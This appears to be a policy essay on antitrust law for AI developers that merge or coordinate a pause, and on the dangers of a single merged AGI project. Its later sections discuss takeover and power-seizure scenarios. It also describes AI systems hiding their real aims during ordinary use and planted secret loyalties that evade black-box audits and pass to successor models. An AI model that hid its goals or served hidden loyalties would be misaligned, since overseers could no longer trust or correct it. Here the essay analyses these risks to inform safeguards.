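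The safety argument for a merger could help the government's case against it, because executives who wrote that merging would end a dangerous race would be close to admitting that it would lessen competition. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to allow an anticompetitive merger on the basis of "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The companies' lawyers would therefore prefer to talk about pooled chips and faster research, which are the features of a merger most likely to speed up AI development.

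The federal agencies might decide not to sue, particularly if the administration thought a merger would extend the American lead over China. But states, customers and competitors can bring their own cases even if the agencies let the merger through.

Section 7 also applies to joint ventures and to purchases of part of a company. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that the chemical company du Pont had violated it by owning 23% of General Motors, even though General Motors was a customer, not a competitor. In the earlier hypothetical race, two developers had to swap more than a quarter of their shares before caution was in their interest. The Clayton Act also generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies, so developers that swapped shares could not simply put the same people on both boards.

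### What changes when two companies become one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", but a company cannot conspire with itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns count as one company for this purpose. A merged developer could therefore halt all its training for a year without making an illegal agreement. Section 2 would still apply if the developer had a monopoly, but a monopolist has to shut out competitors to violate that section, so slowing its own work would not be enough.

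One AI developer might lawfully buy another and shut down its training, while the two could be sued for agreeing to pause training for a month. The merger is the larger step, but the law is more lenient towards it, partly because mergers can produce real savings and partly because the government can review them in advance.

This freedom starts only when the merger is complete. Until then the companies must keep competing, and acting as one company is an offence known as gun-jumping. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million penalty for it, after the buyers halted new drilling at the company they were acquiring. Two AI developers waiting for approval could not legally agree to hold back their next models, so the race between them would continue throughout the review, which can take a year or more for a disputed merger.

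### Agreements between companies that stay separate

Some agreements between competitors are "illegal per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a company that loses a case can owe three times the damage it caused, and that state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

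Courts usually judge joint development under the rule of reason because the partners are making something together. Texaco and Shell formed a joint venture that combined their oil refining and petrol sales in the western United States and charged the same price for both brands. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the shared price was not automatically illegal price-fixing, because the venture was setting the price of its own products. By the same logic, a joint company for the largest training runs could probably decide when to train and release its own models.

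The partners' promises about their separate businesses are riskier. In *American Needle* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that American football teams could be conspiring when they licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, because each team was still an independent business. A and B's promise not to train large models alone would face similar scrutiny.

Courts may accept such a promise if the joint work reasonably requires it. A and B could argue that neither would share its secrets with a partner that was using them to train a competing model. That argument would be stronger if the promise covered only similar models and ended with the project.

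An agreement whose only content is to slow down has no joint product to justify it. Felstead goes through the four versions of a pause in the *Coordinated Pausing* proposal:

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
2. The developers sign a contract to pause if a model fails certain tests. A court might treat this as a limit on output and condemn it per se.
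3. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one developer's model fails. This still lets one company's failed test hold back another's products, but independent and objective tests would give the developers a better argument for the rule of reason.
4. A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate competition law.

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help prove that the companies have an agreement. A pause that is easy to defend in court is therefore likely to be easy for a developer to abandon.

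OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting another developer would presumably require that developer's agreement, and Felstead thinks a court might see this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. He doesn't predict that it would, because so much depends on the terms. OpenAI could avoid the Sherman Act problem by selling itself to the other developer, but the sale would have to pass the merger test.

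### Why courts resist the safety defence

In the leading case, the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper, worse work, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act. Engineers who wanted an exception for safety reasons would have to ask Congress.

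The engineers' argument is uncomfortably close to the case for slowing an AI race. In both, competitors say that rivalry gives them a reason to cut corners and that outsiders would bear the harm. The Court's answer also makes practical sense, because almost any cartel can claim that it protects quality, and judges are poorly placed to decide which industries would be safer with less competition. The carmakers accused of delaying pollution controls also presented their joint research as a public service.

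A court could still distinguish a pause in AI development from the engineers' ban on bidding. The ban covered every project, however simple, whereas a pause could apply only after a model failed a particular test. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But American courts usually look for benefits to competition in the market concerned, so harm to outsiders may be the hardest kind to get them to consider.

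Developers would do better to argue that safety work improves the product. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court considered an agreement among elite universities not to compete for students by offering larger scholarships. It told the trial court to take seriously the claim that the agreement widened access for poorer students, because wider access would give more people a choice of university. AI developers could similarly argue that customers will buy AI only if they trust it. This argument might work for shared tests and standards, which leave each company free to release any product that passes. It is less suited to an agreed limit on capabilities, because customers would get a weaker product than competition would have given them.

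### Protections that already exist

Hundreds of American research consortia have registered under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, not three times as much. The Act covers experiments, testing, the exchange of research information and joint production, so Felstead thinks it would protect much shared safety work, such as designing tests for dangerous behaviour.

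The Act's exclusions matter more for a joint AI project. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict what the partners sell or that divide a market between them, and Felstead concludes that a pause would probably fall outside its protection. It also excludes promises to stay out of other research, unless they are reasonably needed to stop a partner from misusing shared secrets. A and B's promise not to train large models alone would be protected only if it met that test. Informal cooperation may not qualify, because the Act applies to people who make or carry out a contract. The Act also does not authorize mergers.

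Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. In July 2020 it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for COVID-19. That plan was meant to increase production, so the letter is only a partial precedent for AI developers that want to slow down. Such letters also do not bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

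General guidelines would save each group of companies from having to ask. Until December 2024, the agencies had guidelines with a "safety zone" for joint research if there were at least three other independent and comparable research efforts. A venture between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified if Google, SpaceXAI and Meta all counted as comparable. Adding Google to the venture would have left too few competitors. Felstead doubts that the old limits would help frontier developers much, but sees them as a model for a new safe harbour for safety research. Felstead reports that by June 2026 the agencies had opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and that several responses asked for protection for safety work.

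The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection through "voluntary agreements". The government can bring competitors together if it finds a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the resulting agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment.

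An agreement of this kind could plausibly cover joint work on securing model weights or stopping AI agents from attacking power grids. A slowdown would be a less natural use of a law designed to expand production, though nothing obvious rules one out if it protected infrastructure. The defence requires the government's cooperation and would not cover a merger or anything the companies did outside the agreement.

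### The rules in Europe

American developers would need European approval for a merger too, because the European Union reviews mergers between companies with large enough sales there, wherever they are based. The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. It applies the same test to a joint venture that operates as an independent business. A joint company that only trained models for its owners might not count as independent, and the rules on agreements between companies would then apply instead.

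Those rules allow an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Joint research by competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they meet certain other conditions. The partners may even promise not to do competing research in the same field during the project, as long as they are free to resume it afterwards. A and B would need such a promise, and the exemption is more generous about it than the American research act. However, the leading developers would probably exceed 25%, and would then have to justify their agreement individually.

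Europe has sometimes accepted benefits to society as a justification for limiting competition. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers responsible for more than 90% of European washing machine sales to stop making their least efficient models, partly because everyone would benefit from less pollution. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. European law might therefore allow AI developers to agree on a minimum level of safety, but would probably punish them for agreeing not to exceed it.

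### The attempt to win an exemption

Congress can permit what the courts will not. In July 2026 senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to its text in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), it would have exempted two kinds of cooperation:

- **Security work:** Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with AI security risks, including weapons development, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement and theft by foreign powers.
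- **Coordinated delays:** They could exchange information or assistance to coordinate delays or limits on developing, testing or releasing AI, if they first told the attorney general which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

"Assistance" included staff, hardware and software, so developers could have pooled chips for safety research. But security had to be the "exclusive purpose" of the assistance, and no more than an insubstantial part of it could serve any other purpose. Jointly training a model to sell was very unlikely to qualify, and a merger certainly would not have.

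The amendment placed few limits on the companies but gave them uncertain protection. They had to notify the attorney general of a delay but did not need approval, and the text set no time limit. Anyone could still sue them, and they would have had to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The wording exempted the exchange of information and assistance but left it slightly unclear whether the delay itself was exempt.

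Ten days later the senators introduced a separate bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement mentioned coordinated responses to a loss of control over AI, but not coordinated delays. Google supported the bill, as did several AI safety groups and conservative policy organisations. This broad support suggests that sharing information about threats is much less controversial than slowing down. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026).

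Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It had not become law by September, when the heads of the leading developers backed a slowdown and the politics became harder. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies had to wait for an exemption to start work on shared safety requirements.

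Both may be right, since discussing tests is much safer legally than agreeing on a pace. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer whose view is closer to Altman's, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The Associated Press reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican on the Judiciary Committee, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition. The Trump administration also opposed the companies' request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported that the administration called the request "moat-digging", an accusation that the companies were trying to keep competitors out.

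That suspicion is reasonable, but it counts more against a broad exemption than a narrow one. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes two narrow changes rather than a general exemption from competition law. The first would amend the research act to allow pauses only in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. The second would create an exemption for exchanging safety information, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. These changes would answer part of Hawley's objection, though someone in government would need the expertise to judge whether a claimed danger is real or a pretext.

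### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their main evidence is that the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

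According to the Associated Press, the subscribers also cite the July statement by employees of the developers as an earlier sign of coordination. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves.

The subscribers will first struggle to prove that there was an agreement. A company can support a rival's essay without promising to follow it, and this essay left the limits on progress to be worked out later. The July statement is even weaker evidence because it asked the US government to act, and American law generally protects competitors that lobby together. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, which seems difficult if the companies kept releasing better models at the same pace.

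The suit could become stronger if the companies later adopted a common pace, because their September statements would then look like the start of a plan. The suit may therefore deter them from doing so even if it fails. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling or a settlement.

Almost all of this dispute is about slowing down. The subscribers did not challenge joint research or a merger, and the proposed exemptions would not have permitted a merger. Developers that wanted to merge could use the ordinary merger process without a special law, but two of the leading developers would probably need one if the government or a state opposed their merger.

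Congress has passed such a law before. In 1966 it exempted the merger of America's two professional football leagues, in a provision attached to an unrelated tax bill. That exemption required the merger to increase the number of teams, whereas AI developers would be seeking one to reduce the number of competitors.

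## What could go wrong after rivals combine?

Even a merger that regulators approved and both boards wanted could leave the world less safe. China might speed up in response, the merged developer might become too powerful for anyone to check, and former employees might start new competitors. The most detailed analysis of these dangers is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They imagine the US government merging every American developer, or closing all but the leading one, so that a single organisation trains all new frontier models. Their best guess is that this would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very unsure. A merger of two companies out of five would probably have similar but weaker effects.

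### Competition can reward safety

A single American project would have no American competitor to race. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit would be smaller than it sounds, partly because regulation could also restrain several competing developers. Teams inside one organisation can also be rivals, as Google Brain and DeepMind sometimes were. A board may choose to let its teams compete, though it can stop them more easily than two companies can agree to stop competing.

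Competition also gives developers some reasons to be careful. Rivals can look for faults in each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They can also publish safety research to seem more responsible, and compete for customers who want safer products. A merged company could have two teams check each other's work, but it would have less reason to publish what they found.

Publishing and customer demand look like weaker incentives. In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a commenter wrote in 2025 that developers mostly share safety research that has no direct use in products and keep the rest to themselves. The commenter added that many people had switched to more capable models even though those models lied blatantly, and a co-author of the article agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers. Buyers also cannot see the most serious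 faults, because an AI system hiding its real aims would probably behave well in everyday use. Competition may therefore reduce annoying errors but do little to prevent rare disasters.

### More developers, more chances of disaster

Extra developers can add risk even if none of them rushes. The same commenter compares building AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems, so more developers means more draws. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 26% with six.

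The author replied that one developer's success might protect everyone. A careful developer could find and share a reliable way to make AI do what people intend, or it could push the others to change by proving that ordinary training produces dangerous systems. If five developers each had an independent 40% chance of finding such a method, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%.

Both calculations exaggerate the effect of the number of developers, since developers use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together. The main disagreement is about whether a safe system can stop a dangerous one. The commenter thinks attack is easier than defence, because people are easy to kill and threats often work. The author expects one good developer to outweigh a bad one for the next few years, but accepts that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world.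 By 2025 the author had become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### How China might respond

Pooling American chips might extend the US lead over China, but that depends on what China does. Suppose the US is seven months ahead, which is roughly Finke's estimate, and a merger brings American AGI five months closer. If China's pace doesn't change, the lead grows to 12 months. If China merges its own developers and also gains five months, the lead stays at seven months, but both countries reach AGI earlier, with less safety research done.

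Davidson and Hadshar expect China to speed up and try harder to steal American models, and mention that it might blockade Taiwan to slow the US down. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy, or because fewer independent teams would try fewer ideas. In the forum discussion, one commenter blames decades of slow progress in fusion energy on a faction that won most of the public money for a single type of reactor. Another thinks fusion had to wait for better materials and electronics. A slow project would have more time for safety research but would lose some of the lead that was supposed to let it pause.

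The government's reason for creating the project could affect whether the project ever paused. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Leaders who had spent billions to beat China would find it politically hard to stop once they were ahead. Companies that merged for safety might avoid this problem, unless they had won approval by promising to beat China.

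### One target or several

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. One commenter in the forum discussion illustrates the advantage with invented odds. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model weights from any one project, they have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once against three. If they have to divide their effort, so that each attempt has only a 33% chance, the total is still 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance of theft from each was no more than about 21%.

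A single project would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could be harder to guard. In the article's example, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000 employees, any of whom could be a spy or make a mistake.

One author expects that the US government could protect two to five projects well enough to resist attacks by other states. If so, the number of projects matters less than whether the government insists on strong security. Merging would probably do more to stop attacks by criminals and smaller countries than attacks by China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive.

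### How much power one project would have

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could end up governing the world without planning to:

1. The people who run the project decide whose instructions the AGI will follow.
2. If the AGI quickly helps to build much better successors, the project soon has far more capable systems than anyone else.
3. The project could use them to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from developing similar AI.
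4. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

This is speculative, and it would not happen if progress were slow enough for others to catch up. A private company is less likely to get that far than a government, because its government has much more force and could take it over. The article therefore favours control by several democratic governments, which could resist if one of them became authoritarian. But it warns that excluded countries might take drastic action, such as stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety or launching military strikes. To discourage this, the project would have to share major benefits with them and convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

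Merging all the American developers would remove some obstacles to this outcome. Davidson and Hadshar note that no other American company would have a comparable model, and that the merged project would face less pressure to sell its best one. It would probably also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one president. Fewer outside experts could detect secret loyalties, hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. For example, an AI adviser to the government might subtly favour the people who built it. In the worst case, a small group could use such systems to seize power permanently.

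Keeping AI companies separate does not guarantee wide access or independence from the state either. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* describes how Anthropic gave partners including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase privileged access to its Mythos model for cyber defence. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that President Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies in June 2026. Still, when several companies have similar models, customers refused by one can try another, and a group that wanted to seize power would face others with comparable AI.

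### What would change the verdict

Davidson and Hadshar list ways in which their verdict against a single project could be wrong:

- The government can protect one project from theft, but not several.
- Regulation fails to restrain racing between American companies.
- China cannot speed up as much as the US.
- Someone finds a reliable way to make a single project share access to its AI and to prevent a coup.
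- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, is likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
- A good version of a single project turns out to be achievable, or the realistic versions of several projects turn out to be bad.
- A single project is coming whatever anyone does, so the only choice is what kind.

The argument that regulation will fail has become stronger since the paper was written, because the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown and the developers' commitments to the White House are only voluntary. A commenter in the forum discussion argues that rules strict enough to work would centralise control anyway, because one body would decide who could train what. A co-author disagrees, because a regulator that licenses several developers does not itself control their AI. That distinction seems right and is a good reason to try licensing before a merger.

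Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. For example, merging might cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If both outcomes are equally bad, merging isn't worthwhile when the takeover risk starts at 8%, because it removes only two points of that risk, but it is at 40%, where it removes ten. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so readers who think it is much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger.

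In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, by contrast, their colleague William MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. The two views are compatible if several governments can check one another better than one government can check itself. Davidson and Hadshar also think the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the number of projects.

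### Who would start competing again

After a merger, investors will still be willing to pay researchers who know how to build frontier models. Some of those researchers might start a new competitor, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

Newcomers can now raise money much faster. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several other leading researchers to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that the company will use its system to improve its own AI first. The company received thousands of applications within a day. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that it had raised $1.2 billion and built a team of 43 by December.

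Other departures followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Two researchers left Anthropic after barely a year and founded Mirendil, which raised $200 million to sell self-improving AI research (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). A team of former DeepMind researchers was seeking up to $700 million in September (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Ineffable Intelligence, which investors value at $5 billion, has been hiring from DeepMind to pursue superintelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

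None of these companies is a frontier developer yet. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is about a hundredth of what Anthropic expects to keep from its stock market listing and private share sale. People who leave an AI developer can begin research almost at once, but they need a rich backer to train the largest models. Google is backing its own former employees at Discovery Loop with money and computing power.

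These researchers left even though there had been no merger. A merger would probably lead to more departures, since some teams would have overlapping jobs and others would work for leaders they distrusted. A merger could also make starting a company more profitable. Davidson and Hadshar note that a second project is worthwhile if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. If a single developer had revenue of 100 and training cost 30, a newcomer that took half the revenue would still make a profit of 20.

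Existing developers outside the merger would not need to start from scratch. Meta, or any other American developer left out of the deal, could hire the merged company's unhappy staff and offer products that the merged company was holding back. Chinese developers could release such products as open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. If the merged company stopped advancing for a year, Chinese developers who started seven months behind and kept their pace would end the year five months ahead.

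### What it would cost to keep newcomers out

The merged company could try to keep its staff with shares they would lose by leaving. This would work less well on people who were already rich or who wanted to leave over safety concerns. The company could not rely on contracts that forbid staff to join or start a competitor, because California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce them. Congress could override that rule for AI, but employees would then lose much of their power to object to reckless decisions, because a threat to leave is most effective when they have somewhere else to go.

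Cutting off the supply of chips would be more effective. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the US government might do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to accept defence contracts and lets it control how they distribute essential supplies. If a government project took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a formal ban. People disagree about whether the government could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

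Universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses also need AI chips, so the government would have to ration them or set a limit that affected only the largest training runs. A limit would cost less, but officials would have to lower it as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Officials would also have to track chips companies already owned. None of this would stop China, so the US would need either an agreement with China or a lasting lead.

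The political risk may be even greater. Competitors are one of the main checks on a powerful AI project, and a government able to stop every newcomer would have removed that check. A merged project therefore depends more on its internal safeguards as fewer competitors remain outside it.

### Safeguards for a single project

| Safeguard | What it would do | How a powerful project could escape it |
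|---|---|---|
| **Selling access to near-frontier models** | Let outsiders use AI almost as good as the project's own | Raise the price or switch off access |
| **Licensing weights** | Let outsiders run and adapt their own copies | Stop licensing new models |
| **Limiting the project to training and testing** | Leave products and customers to other companies | Use its best model internally |
| **Outside inspection** | Require independent approval for dangerous steps | Withhold information, or get the government to replace the inspectors |
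| **Checks for secret loyalties** | Reveal whom the AI really serves | Keep the inspectors away from the newest models |

Selling access is the easiest safeguard to introduce, because developers already do it. It is also the easiest to reverse, as OpenAI showed when it stopped supplying Cursor. Davidson and Hadshar argue that competing companies must sell good products to survive, whereas a single project would do so only by choice.

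Licensed weights are harder to take back. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring a leading developer to sell model weights to other AGI projects. The models sold would be ones trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the developer's best model. Buyers would be a year behind if effective compute grows tenfold in a year, but only a month behind if self-improving AI makes it grow tenfold in a month. A rule that let the leader wait a year before selling would leave buyers much further behind when progress was fastest.

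Licensing the project's weights to other companies would make them easier to steal, because they would be held in more places. Buyers that train their own frontier models would also stay close behind the leader, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. The project could reduce this problem by licensing weights only to companies that adapt models rather than train new ones from scratch.

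That is close to another of their proposals, in which the project does only the initial training and safety testing. Several private companies would adapt and sell near-frontier models. They would keep their own staff, chips and customers, so they could resume frontier training if the project abused its position. But the project would still have the strongest model and could use it for research, spying or political advice, so limits on the project would have to cover internal use as well as sales. Davidson and Hadshar also suggest restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

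Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system of outside control in which Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to stop the project. The project's staff would have to present evidence of safety before training a model, after the initial training, before using it internally and before giving it new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe so that decision-makers could not adjust the estimate to suit themselves.

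A single project could enforce such rules without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake it. However, Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the audit team partly on the government's inspectors general. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of that commission and more than a dozen inspectors general. A board that the president could dismiss would be a poor check on the president, though still useful for overseeing engineers and managers. Control by several governments would help if each had its own inspectors and a physical means of stopping the data centres.

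Inspectors would also need to see the AI's weights, its training data and the records of who changed them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that deliberately planted loyalties can escape audits that examine only a model's answers. Inspections would have to start early, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the successors it helped to train.

Licensed weights would probably be the most durable safeguard once the project became powerful, because outsiders would already have copies. The weights would lose value as the project moved ahead, but outsiders could use them to inspect its recent work or start a new competitor. Companies that had kept their own staff and customers would also have some power to resist. Promises to obey a board and access to the project's own computers would be much less secure. But even licensed weights would be useless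 if the government had taken the chips outsiders needed to run them.
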